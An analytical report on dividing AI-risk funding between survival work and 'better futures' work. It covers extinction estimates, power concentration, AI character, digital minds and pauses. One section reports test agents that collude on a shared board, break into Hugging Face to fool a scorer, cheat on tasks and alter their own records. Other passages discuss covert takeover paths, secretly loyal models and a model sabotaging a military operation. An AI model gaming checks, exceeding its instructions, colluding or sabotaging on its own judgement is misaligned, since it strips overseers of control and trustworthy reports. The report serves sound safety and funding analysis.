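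Survival work is easier to justify without appealing to the far future, though. DiGiovanni notes that if we may set aside consequences we are clueless about, we should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone benefits people alive today, and Manheim observed that nobody has to be a longtermist to care about it. Preventing a dictatorship also has near-term benefits, but deciding who should own distant galaxies does not. A funder persuaded by DiGiovanni would therefore cut much of her better-futures work before cutting pandemic defence.

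### What a funder could measure

No funder will live to see whether a grant improved the far future. Funders also won't learn whether a survival grant prevented extinction, since humanity may reach 2100 with or without it. But survival work provides better feedback along the way. A laboratory can test whether an AI system deceives its supervisors, and nearly everyone would agree that deception is a failure. If a funder's project succeeds in getting a country to give legal rights to digital minds, the funder may still not know whether the change was an improvement.

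DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our judgement about outcomes on a given scale if we understand what produces them and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. A funder could apply both conditions to nearer outcomes, such as these:

| Outcome | What she could check | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of a rule | Whether officials or companies used the funded work | Whether they would have adopted the rule anyway |
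| Persistence of a rule | Whether it survives elections, new managers and commercial pressure | Whether it would survive the arrival of AGI |
| Values in AI systems | Whether systems behave as intended in tests, even after retraining | Whether more capable systems will do the same, and whether the values are good |
| Dispersed power | How many people or organisations control advanced AI and the armed forces | Whether they will use their power well |

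Adoption is the easiest to observe but a poor guide on its own, because a popular rule may need no help. Persistence is more useful, because whether a norm lasts until lock-in depends directly on its chance of reversal. Persistence can also be measured. Among 100 similar rules, about 10 would disappear within a decade if the yearly chance of reversal were 1%, and about 40 if it were 5%. Historians could count reversals among past rules without waiting, but their figures would come from a world without AGI, and AI might make old rules much easier to overturn.

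Tests of AI systems give faster results than either, but they mostly show whether developers got the behaviour they wanted. Dispersed power is a reasonable guide to F only for someone who thinks that open debate and trade lead to better futures.

A funder could also test her own foresight. DiGiovanni suggests trying forecasting methods in fields where new considerations have often overturned earlier conclusions, to see which methods hold up. For instance, the funder could describe obscure past reforms to forecasters, using only what people knew at the time, and ask which would last and which would backfire. If the forecasters did no better than chance over 30 years, she would have good reason to distrust her own judgement about longer periods. If they did well, she could be more confident about the years before lock-in, but not about what happens afterwards.

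## Why keep most of the money on preventing extinction and AI takeover?

A funder who distrusts her forecasts about the far future can still pay to prevent events that almost anyone would call disasters. Most AI safety money already goes to preventing such events. Whether it should continue to go there depends partly on how likely they are.

### How likely are extinction and takeover?

Estimates of the risk run from well under 1% to about 90%, partly because people are answering different questions. Three of the estimates below come from Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion that the Effective Altruism Forum hosted during its debate week. The last column shows how large the flourishing problem is relative to the survival problem if each figure is the whole risk of failing to survive and F is 10%.

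| Source | What the estimate covers | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moorhouse | Extinction of all intelligent life from Earth this century, counting AI systems as life | well under 1% | over 891 |
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 1% | 891 |
| MacAskill | Passing a point of no return for such an extinction this century | 1–5% | 171–891 |
| Metaculus | Extinction | 4% | 216 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe of any kind this century | 16% | 47 |
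| MacAskill | Failing to survive, including lock-in to a near-worthless future | just under 20% | about 36 |
| Greg Colbourn | Misaligned superintelligence wiping out the biosphere this century, without a global moratorium | about 90% | 1 |

Moorhouse wrote that he struggles to imagine an AI catastrophe that leaves no survivors, not even AIs. Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a moratorium, thinks that AI successors would probably not matter morally, so he sees takeover as almost the same as extinction. Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way Earth could lose intelligent life, since he doubts that another species would develop a technological culture like ours. The first four rows leave out most takeovers, so their ratios are too high for a donor comparing survival work with better-futures work.

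The ratio equals the odds of surviving, S/(1 − S), divided by F/(1 − F), so doubling the odds of not surviving halves it. For MacAskill's ratio to fall from 36 to 1, those odds would have to rise 36-fold, from 1:4 to 9:1, which is Colbourn's 90%. Someone less pessimistic than Colbourn can still favour survival work if it makes more progress per dollar, but she can't justify it by the size of the risk alone unless she also expects a much better future than MacAskill does.

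### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had shared a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

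OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises in which they had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The designers of the exercises estimate that 30–40% are impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would check their method. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it.

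More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although they realised that it was unethical and outside their instructions. Some also gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Both findings are especially worrying for a company that relies on one AI system to report another's misconduct.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident feels to her "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to run covertly inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models, and gain control of AI development as staff hand over more of their work. By that point governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

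None of those later steps happened in July. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the full report that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They did tamper with records of their own actions, but their recorded reasoning about the tampering concerned the automated scorer. A commenter on Cotra's post asked whether "rogue agency" was the right description for systems trying very hard to complete a task. That reading is only partly reassuring, because the usual worry about AI takeover is that systems will seize power as a means to some other goal.

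The test conditions also limit what anyone can infer. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity filters switched off. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which could explain why they were willing to help each other. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it made errors and could have misled them.

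So the incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents for days, but weak evidence about how often agents would try to disempower humanity. Suppose a donor puts the risk of failure at 20% and thinks such an incident is twice as likely in worlds heading for failure as in other worlds. Her estimate should rise to 33%, and the ratio should fall from 36 to 18. A donor who already expected agents to behave this way should change her estimate less.

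The incident also gives other people a reason to pay for safety. OpenAI concluded that it must keep its safeguards ahead of its systems' abilities, "including pacing capabilities when needed". Researchers interviewed for Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) thought that tighter security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That favours funding research on agents' goals as well as on how to contain them, though AI companies could provide some of the money.

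### Would AI systems seek that much power?

A month before the attack, the philosopher David Thorstad published a critique of the best-known argument for expecting takeover. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

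- Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for takeover risk needs the third claim, but its defenders mostly support the first. Thorstad agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

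Defenders often reply that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't share those scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't endanger humanity. The well-known examples of AI learning the wrong goal mostly involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys rather than open chests. Modern language models seem to understand morality much better. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

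He also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. If you shuffle which state gets which reward, states that leave more options open come out best in at least as many shuffles as states that leave fewer. Being switched off leaves no options, so "most" agents in this sense would avoid it. Thorstad imagines replacing the off state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If they would, adding such a network would be an easy way to remove the danger. If they wouldn't, counting shuffles is a poor way to predict behaviour, just as a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the road.

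This is a strong objection to using the theorem as evidence of takeover. The reply about language models looks weaker after July, because hundreds of agents recognised that an attack was unethical and joined it anyway. So a model's explanation of why something is wrong is limited evidence of what it will do during a long task. But those agents were closer to Thorstad's bank robber than to someone seeking world domination, so their behaviour supports the second claim more than the third.

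Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish the third claim, which is compatible with a risk of 5% or even 20%. His critique doesn't clearly favour better-futures work either. If AI systems prove obedient, the values of the people who control them matter more, which is a reason to fund it. But Thorstad suggests that doubts about AI risk may make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive.

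Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* also challenges people who accept that the risk is severe. According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper, it argues against treating small reductions in the risk of catastrophe as by far the best use of our resources. The argument applies if the risk stays high in later centuries. If each century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk raises that to five. At a risk of 1% a century, doing so raises it from 99 to 100, so the gain is one century either way. Preventing extinction has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to a very low level. But as MacAskill has pointed out, high later risk also reduces the value of better-futures work, so Thorstad's argument mostly supports causes that benefit people now.

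### Survival leaves room for correction

Extinction can't be undone, but a society with bad values might later acquire better ones. Its members could learn more than we know about ethics, consciousness and what is possible in space. On this view, donors today should help humanity survive the dangerous period and leave the work of improving the future to wiser people.

The argument fails if a ruler or a set of AI-enforced institutions locks in the future before those wiser people get to decide. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill and Mogensen compared the likelihood of lock-in and extinction, though neither offered a calculation. MacAskill said he considers lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, but he said he had not thought about it much and that a lot depends on what counts as lock-in.

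A simple example with invented figures shows how much depends on their disagreement. Suppose that S is 80%, that a society with time to reflect would achieve 50% of the feasible value, and that one locked in early would achieve 5%. Reducing the chance of early lock-in by one percentage point is then always worth 0.0036 of the feasible value, while the value of raising the chance of survival by one percentage point depends on how likely early lock-in is.

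| Chance of early lock-in if we survive | F | Value of one more point of survival | Value of one point less chance of early lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5% | 0.0046 | 0.0036 |
| 31% | 36% | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 50% | 27.5% | 0.0028 | 0.0036 |
| 90% | 9.5% | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |

A point of survival is worth more than a point of improvement to the futures in which we survive only if the chance of early lock-in is below about 31%. Even then, the difference is modest, because a donor who values survival for the sake of later choices must also value keeping those choices open.

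Some better-futures work does that. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, suggests putting expiry dates on major treaties about digital minds and space, so that governments have to renew them. It also suggests temporarily banning claims to resources beyond Earth. A donor who likes the option-value argument should like these proposals if they can work, but governments may never adopt them, or may ignore them once space becomes valuable.

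MacAskill and Assadi also argue that donors who think only extinction has permanent effects would have to stop funding most alignment research as well as most better-futures work, and spend mainly on preventing disasters such as pandemics. This is because an AI takeover would still leave a civilisation descended from ours. A donor who defends the present emphasis on AI has to accept that who controls the future can matter permanently, and then needs some other reason to ignore differences between human rulers.

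### Are most futures either near-best or near-worthless?

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, gives a possible reason. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that nearly every future is either extremely good or almost worthless. If that is true, differences within each group would be too small to matter, so the only important task is to make the extremely good futures more likely.

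If Dichotomy is false, a project can make survival more likely and still make the future worse overall. In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make all future civilisation 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future would fall by about 4%, yet maxipok recommends the world government. That recommendation would be right if the initial risk were above 5%, so the example shows only that the rule can fail.

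One defence of Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. Perhaps people soon run out of selfish uses for vast wealth, so even those with only a weak wish to do good end up using most of it for that. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires never run out. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or to be richer than everyone else. If many people want to be the richest, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. Others will have strong but mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to their god.

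Another defence assumes a limit on how good a future can be, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it. But unless there is also a limit on how bad a future can be, this view may imply that extinction is better than survival with a small chance of a terrible future, which is the opposite of what maxipok implies. MacAskill and Assadi find a limit on badness very implausible, because a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad.

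The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them, so a future without it is worth close to nothing. The evidence for this is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only slowly as the physical stimulus grows, and pleasure may behave similarly.

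Their better reply is that different groups may divide up space. If people who pursue the best use of resources control 30% of it, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, as long as the others don't create anything terrible. A donor who raises that share to 31% improves the future without preventing a catastrophe.

One commenter raised a good objection to *Against Maxipok*, the Forum summary of the paper, arguing that with enough groups the differences between them would average out. Suppose each group independently has a 10% chance of using its territory perfectly and otherwise produces nothing. With ten groups, the value of the future would typically differ from 10% by about nine percentage points. With 10,000 groups, it would typically differ by only about 0.3 points, so nearly all surviving futures would be equally good. The commenter inferred that avoiding extinction before the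 territory was divided would matter most. But a decision made before then could also affect every group at once. For example, if all the groups relied on AI advisers with similar values, better advisers might raise every group's 10% chance.

Another commenter thought MacAskill and Assadi had attacked too strong a version of maxipok. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", and a rule of thumb only has to work better than the alternatives. The commenter suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. Such lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them.

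This is a reasonable defence of maxipok but not of the present funding split. Preventing a permanent human dictatorship would then be a priority under maxipok, yet this report counts it as better-futures work, and it receives little money. Maxipok supports concentrating on AI takeover and extinction only if those are the most likely or most preventable ways to lose nearly everything.

A third commenter argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for choosing them.

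### People alive today, and other moral views

A donor who cares only about people alive today still has reason to prevent extinction. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If the $1.8 billion of AI safety money for 2026 achieved only that, it would cost $2,250 per life. If it instead lowered the chance of AI takeover by 0.01 percentage points, and takeover had a one-in-three chance of killing basically everyone, as Greenblatt estimates, the cost would be $6,750 per life. Nobody knows whether the money achieves even this much. But even if it achieved a thousand times less, the cost per life would still be below the roughly $10 million that the US government uses as the value of saving one.

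Tremlett doubts that the government's figure means much here, since officials use it for much smaller trade-offs, but the margin is large enough that his doubt matters little. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Future Matters, the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer say that reducing extinction risk can be highly cost-effective even if we give possible future lives relatively little weight, provided we have some understanding of what will reduce the risk.

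Views that give extinction less weight mostly concern people who don't yet exist. On person-affecting views, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher at the symposium, holds a version that he summarised as "Make people happy, not make happy people". On his view, extinction would be terrible for billions of people alive now, but the absence of later generations would not be a further loss. But if those generations do exist, their lives will matter and they could vastly outnumber us, so St Jules gives priority to making things go well for them.

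MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will be born. A campaign that improves the 25th century also replaces its inhabitants with different people, so it doesn't benefit anyone who would otherwise have lived then. On the strictest person-affecting views, most of the value of better-futures work therefore disappears too, leaving the value of protecting people alive today. St Jules replied that on wider person-affecting views, it is better for a happier person to exist instead of a less happy one. People who hold these wider views have a strong reason to favour better-futures work over survival work.

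Mogensen rejects the idea that adding happy people is neutral. He asks us to compare four outcomes. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B should be better than A, because it replaces a miserable life with two good ones. B and C seem equally good, since they contain the same number of people at the same levels. C and D contain the same people and the same total, 9, so D seems no worse than C. (Mogensen mistakenly wrote that D has a higher total, but this doesn't affect his argument.) So if B is better than A, D must also be better than A. But D differs from A only by adding one happy person, which is supposed to be neutral. To keep neutrality, we would have to deny that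 B is better than A.

St Jules called this argument "pretty compelling" against a single ranking of outcomes, but thinks ethics should be about what is better for particular individuals. Lukas Gloor replied that the right comparison depends on who already exists and which options are available. The argument makes neutrality harder to defend, but many careful people still hold some form of it.

One participant suggested that broad agreement on preventing extinction also makes it more tractable, because it brings more allies, while work on values is more neglected. MacAskill accepted both points but thinks neglect matters more. He recalled being very sceptical at first that anyone could do much about AI takeover, and said that years of research and new organisations had proved him wrong. Work on better futures may also prove more tractable than it looks, but his example is a field that succeeded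 in attracting money and talent, and others may have stayed intractable.

Tyler John, who is more sympathetic to trajectory change than most, described it as a long-term power grab by people with a particular set of values. He called this description cynical and oversimplified, but it identifies a real problem. Promoting one group's values invites opposition, some of it justified, while few people will oppose a project that stops a pandemic. This objection is strongest against work with a specific moral aim and weakest against work that spreads power or delays permanent decisions.

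### Safety spending is small too

One reason not to move money from survival work to better-futures work is that survival work is not well funded itself. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024.

The gap has since narrowed. Dividing the same $9–15 billion by Manifund's 2026 total of about $1.8 billion gives a ratio between 5 and 8. If climate philanthropy had grown by 10% a year since 2023, the ratio would be between about 7 and 11. The comparison with the original ratio of 20 is rough, because Coefficient and Manifund may count different grants. Coefficient's figures imply that AI safety received $450–750 million in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 is similar, even though Coefficient's own giving more than doubled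 that year.

Even a reliable ratio would be weak evidence of how much money AI safety needs, because fields differ in how many good projects they have, and climate work has had decades to build organisations that can spend billions. But someone who thinks AI is at least as dangerous as climate change can reasonably conclude that AI safety deserves more money.

That conclusion is about how much to spend in total rather than how to divide it. New money could come from climate philanthropy, luxury spending or first-time donors, and none of it would have to come out of survival work. If a small budget is a reason to give more, that reason is stronger for better-futures work, since survival work probably receives at least 16 times as much.

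Coefficient Giving also said that it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. This was partly because Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups, and because many organisations want to avoid depending on a single funder. A new donor may therefore do more good by supporting organisations Good Ventures doesn't fund than by adding to its largest grants. Some of those organisations work on survival, and others, such as Forethought, work on better futures.

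## What can better-futures money buy, and how much of it is safety work already?

Better-futures money can only fund projects that exist or could start soon. MacAskill lists the main candidates in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* and admits that they are closer to "proof of concept" than finished proposals. Most fall into five areas: preventing people from using AI to seize power, shaping the character of AI systems, deciding the status of digital minds, governing space, and building AI tools for reasoning and coordination. All five matter for the long run mainly if AI makes some choices permanent. Each also includes projects that would make extinction or takeover less likely.

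### Preventing seizures of power

In 1991 the leaders of a Soviet coup ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses the case to show how much can depend on a few people's refusal. If the soldiers and officials were AI systems, coup plotters might not need anyone else's consent.

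Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, describes two more routes. The people who control the best AI systems could keep them for themselves. Or someone could train a model to be secretly loyal, so that it would favour its master in millions of small decisions once governments and markets relied on it. Longview thinks hard-to-reverse steps could plausibly come within five years.

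Longview offered grants in twelve areas, ranging from surveillance law to chains of command for autonomous weapons. The grants were typically $100,000 to $2 million a year and lasted 6 to 18 months. Longview suggests, for example, creating an independent registry of model fingerprints. A company or government could check the model it was running against the registry to see whether anyone had altered it. Longview warns that tools like this could also help a state control what companies train.

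Looking for a secret loyalty is much like looking for a misaligned goal, since the model would conceal either one. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an organisation that would audit every AI model for sabotage and test whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audits. Those audits might also catch a model that was planning its own takeover. Limits on domestic surveillance would do much less to prevent an AI takeover.

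Some better-futures work could even make takeover more likely. MacAskill wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company or general controls it all, but that means more companies might build something dangerous. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), he said that many people who worry about existential risk favour concentrated power for this kind of reason. He prefers a coalition of democracies that builds superintelligence together, because its members are unlikely to all become dictatorships. If each of five members independently had a 20% chance of becoming one, there would be about a 6% chance that at least three did. The chances wouldn't be independent, though, because the same technology would tempt every government at once.

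### The character of AI systems

MacAskill and Davidson use "AI character" to mean how a whole AI system handles ethically important choices, including the effect of any instructions and filters a company adds to the model. If AI systems come to do most of the world's work, the few companies that train them will in effect choose the character of most of the world's workforce.

In one example, a general planning a coup tells an AI system to make a new regiment loyal only to him and capable of breaking the law. A system that follows any instruction it has no rule against will do it, while one with a different character will refuse and report him. Much more often, an AI system's character would affect how it answers someone who asks how to vote. The effects could last because people's expectations of AI are still forming and each generation of models helps build the next.

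The main objection is that companies have little choice about their models' characters. Customers want helpful systems, armies want systems that don't refuse orders, and a determined user can retrain a model or split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. MacAskill and Davidson reply that successful companies already give their models different characters. They add that competition hardly affects behaviour in rare situations, because no company loses customers over how its model would act in a constitutional crisis. This seems right about companies, but a general planning a coup would have a strong reason to look for a model that won't refuse.

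A few people inside AI companies do most of this work. MacAskill told Wiblin that most companies have too few people doing it, and that Google DeepMind reportedly had no team for it. A grant could pay for an independent evaluator, the project Forethought ranks first. The evaluator would compare each company's published rules with how its models behave in long conversations, in groups and under pressure, and publicise the differences. Forethought doesn't give a price, but an organisation of Forethought's size would cost about $4.1 million a year.

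Character work probably overlaps with survival work more than anything else on the list does. Developers might find it easier to instil an aversion to holding power than a precise set of goals. A model trained to be honest, deferential and short-sighted might also stay safe if one of those traits failed to take hold. MacAskill and Davidson say alignment researchers have told them that good character training makes models behave better in new situations, but cite no experiment.

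### The status of digital minds

If most future minds are digital, as MacAskill expects, the first laws about them could set precedents for how they are treated. He also expects AI systems to get some rights soon, because it will be commercially useful for them to sign contracts, as corporations do.

Longview Philanthropy's money for digital minds goes to research, public education and fellowships. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic worried that the fellowships would attract people to the welfare of today's models, and that few would ever consider what kinds of mind a spacefaring civilisation should create. The fund's manager replied that his goal is to improve the long-run future if AI doesn't take over, and that broad research and field-building are among the best ways to do that. Another participant argued that society will settle such questions politically, so the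 best preparation is a community with a reputation for good research. Longview could test the critic's prediction by checking what its fellows work on a few years later.

Rights could also help prevent takeover by making deals possible. Suppose a misaligned AI system has a 50% chance of seizing the whole world economy, which MacAskill values at roughly a quadrillion dollars. If the system values every dollar equally, humans would have to offer it $500 trillion not to try. But if it values each doubling of its wealth equally, and has $1 million that it would keep even if it failed, it would settle for about $32 billion. If failure would leave it with only $1,000, it would settle for $1 billion. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AI systems to be risk-averse and give them an income they could lose.

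An AI system can't sue a company that breaks its promise, and it may suspect that any offer is a test. Forethought suggests an independent broker that would hold AI systems' money in escrow, build a record of paying them, and never lie to them. The broker would be doing survival work, but it would need the kind of law that people who study digital minds are trying to write. That law could also backfire, because a misaligned system with money and the right to hire people would be better placed to seize power.

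### Governing space

The first country or company to build self-replicating industry beyond Earth might gain more power than the rest of the world combined, without attacking anyone. The United States already has a large lead. In a November 2026 podcast summarised in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Nearly all the resources that could eventually be used lie outside the solar system, and governments might divide them up early as part of a wider settlement over AI.

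Forethought has been running a six-month fellowship on space governance with three full-time scholars and the equivalent of one or two more staff, including experts in space law. At Forethought's average cost of about $315,000 per person per year, the fellowship would cost between $630,000 and $790,000, or less if fellows earn less than permanent staff. Forethought also wants someone to found a think tank on AI and space. It reports that the space industry apparently spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small organisation might have some influence. Its policy ideas include inspecting everything launched beyond Earth's orbit, sharing the solar system's resources among everyone alive, and banning interstellar travel until a fixed date such as 2100.

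Even Forethought is much less confident about space than about its other projects, because space may start to matter only late in the transition to advanced AI. Moorhouse, who works there, wrote in the *Better Futures discussion thread* that people shouldn't expect binding treaties to hold, and that he doesn't think space should be effective altruism's next big cause. Little of the work on space would prevent a catastrophe. One exception is making sure that data centres in orbit obey their home countries' AI laws.

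### Tools for reasoning and coordination

Some AI tools might help people make important decisions well, including decisions about everything above. One proposed tool would record what public figures predict and promise, then score them on what happened. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from people being more careful once they know they are being scored. Another tool would let two rivals prove that they are keeping an agreement without showing each other their secrets. An AI system would inspect the confidential data and report only whether each side had complied.

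Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, in typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It mainly wanted to improve decisions about global catastrophic risks, though it expected only a minority of projects to address those risks directly. In February 2026, after applications had closed, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of these projects than planned. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* invites related work on how people can keep control as they delegate more to AI.

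A more ambitious plan is to automate research on large strategic questions, such as how to design institutions for digital minds. Forethought thinks getting AI systems to do this even three to six months sooner could matter a great deal. AI systems may become good at philosophy and strategy later than at other skills, because few examples of excellent work exist and even experts disagree about which answers are right. A grant could pay graduate students to rate arguments, and developers could use the ratings to train and test models. Forethought guesses training would take dozens of times more ratings than researchers have collected so far.

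Better tools help whoever uses them, including people with bad aims, and they might speed up AI development. Coefficient considered the risk of speeding up AI and judged the net effect more likely to be good, partly because its grants were small.

### Which projects serve both aims?

The table divides each area by whether the work would also lower the chance of extinction or takeover. The prices for AI character and space are the estimates above.

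| Area | Serves both aims | Mainly improves surviving futures | Example and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures of power | Audits for hidden loyalties; safeguards on autonomous weapons | Limits on surveillance; oversight of governments' AI | Longview grants, $100,000–$2M a year |
| AI character | Honesty; aversion to power and risk | How AI advises people about votes and values | Independent evaluator, about $4.1M a year |
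| Digital minds | Property and contract rights that allow deals | Research on consciousness and welfare | Longview applied grants, $50,000–$2M |
| Space | Rules for data centres in orbit | Ownership of other star systems | Six-month fellowship, about $0.7M |
| Reasoning and coordination | Forecasts of catastrophe; checks on treaties | Scoring public figures; finding compromises | Coefficient's call, $8–10M planned |

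Of the eight projects Forethought recommends, only the space institute belongs almost entirely in the third column. Making deals with AI systems is survival work, and the other six projects could serve both aims.

The earlier middle estimate for all better-futures work in 2026 was about $65 million, of which about $29 million went to work that has little point unless humanity survives. The remaining $36 million, or 55% of the total, is roughly the most that could also be paying for safety, apart from any digital-minds money that helps to make deals possible. More than half of that $36 million is Macroscopic's assumed spending on cooperation between AI systems, so the true share could be much lower.

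A project can also serve both aims unequally. If S is 80% and F is 10%, safety accounts for half of a project's value only if the project raises S by eight times as many percentage points as F. If F is instead 45%, meaning that a surviving future is expected to be worth 45% of the best feasible one, the project would have to raise S by only 1.8 times as many.

### An AI that only obeys

The two aims conflict most directly over how obedient AI should be. A system that always lets people correct it or switch it off, a trait known as corrigibility, is less likely to take over. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *AI character is a big deal* calls corrigibility a classic example of a safer target for developers. But a perfectly obedient system, which MacAskill compares to a hammer that works as well on a head as on a nail, would also help a dictator.

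Giving AI systems strong moral views creates other dangers. In another of MacAskill and Davidson's examples, a model with an admirable character concludes that a military operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the model's developer of building an ideological weapon, and the army switches to a rival model that simply follows instructions. If the first model's values were wrong, its independence could contribute to a takeover.

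The lower F is, the more extra takeover risk is worth accepting to raise it by a given amount. Suppose that training AI to obey gives an S of 80% and an F of 10%, and that training it to refuse some orders would raise F to 11%. The change would be worthwhile as long as S fell by less than 7.3 percentage points. If F instead rose from 45% to 46%, S could fall by only 1.7 points. Nobody knows how much either kind of training changes S or F.

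Refusal is a sensible compromise, because a system can decline to help with a coup and still let people switch it off. Letting it commit sabotage or report crimes on its own initiative requires much more trust in its judgement. MacAskill would go a little further and give AI systems some mild, uncontroversial drives to benefit society. He and Davidson also suggest agreeing in advance on rules that a broad coalition of powerful groups could accept, and letting each group check that models follow them. Such rules might prevent a backlash like the president's, though powerful groups may be willing to allow things that hurt everyone else.

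Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they knew it was unethical, so we can't assume that a model will refuse to take part in unethical acts just because its stated values are good. Funding an evaluator that tests whether models refuse under realistic pressure therefore seems more useful than funding another proposal for what their values should be.

### Pause now or later?

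A pause in AI development could serve both aims by giving researchers more time to work on alignment and everyone else more time to figure out what should follow. Supporters of a pause disagree about when it would do the most good.

The disagreement surfaced in April 2026, after *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to question Moorhouse about the essays. One commenter was surprised that MacAskill, who expects so little of the average surviving future, would rather pause once AI reaches human level than pause immediately. The commenter argued that many chances to improve the future come early in the transition and that few people are working on them yet, so some are lost permanently each year without a pause. During a pause, researchers could study how philosophy makes progress, so that AI could become better at it. They could also persuade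 companies to build systems that care about doing what is right while remaining unsure what that is.

Davidson replied that a pause would plausibly do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with those problems. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He stressed that his view was tentative and accepted that arguing about dates could make any pause less likely.

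The commenter asked why there could be only one pause. An early pause could establish the institutions and the precedent for another. Waiting to pause might also produce AI that speeds up coding and science much more than philosophy, which has too little training data and no quick way to check answers. Such systems could set philosophy back by persuading people of bad ideas.

Davidson answered that the world may have a limited willingness to pause and should use it carefully. He thought stopping soon after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful, and that a pause that achieved little could make the next one harder. He also suspected that slowing down would be better than a full stop that caused the same total delay, because researchers could deal with problems as they arose. He expected AI to accelerate philosophy more than experimental science, since philosophers don't have to wait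 for experiments.

Davidson's own figure is weaker support for waiting than it seems. If the world can pause only once, and a later pause is worth ten times as much as one now, waiting is better only if the later pause has more than a 10% chance of happening. If the world can pause twice, pausing now is better unless it lowers the chance of the later pause by more than ten percentage points. The choice therefore depends mostly on politics, and neither of them offered much evidence about that.

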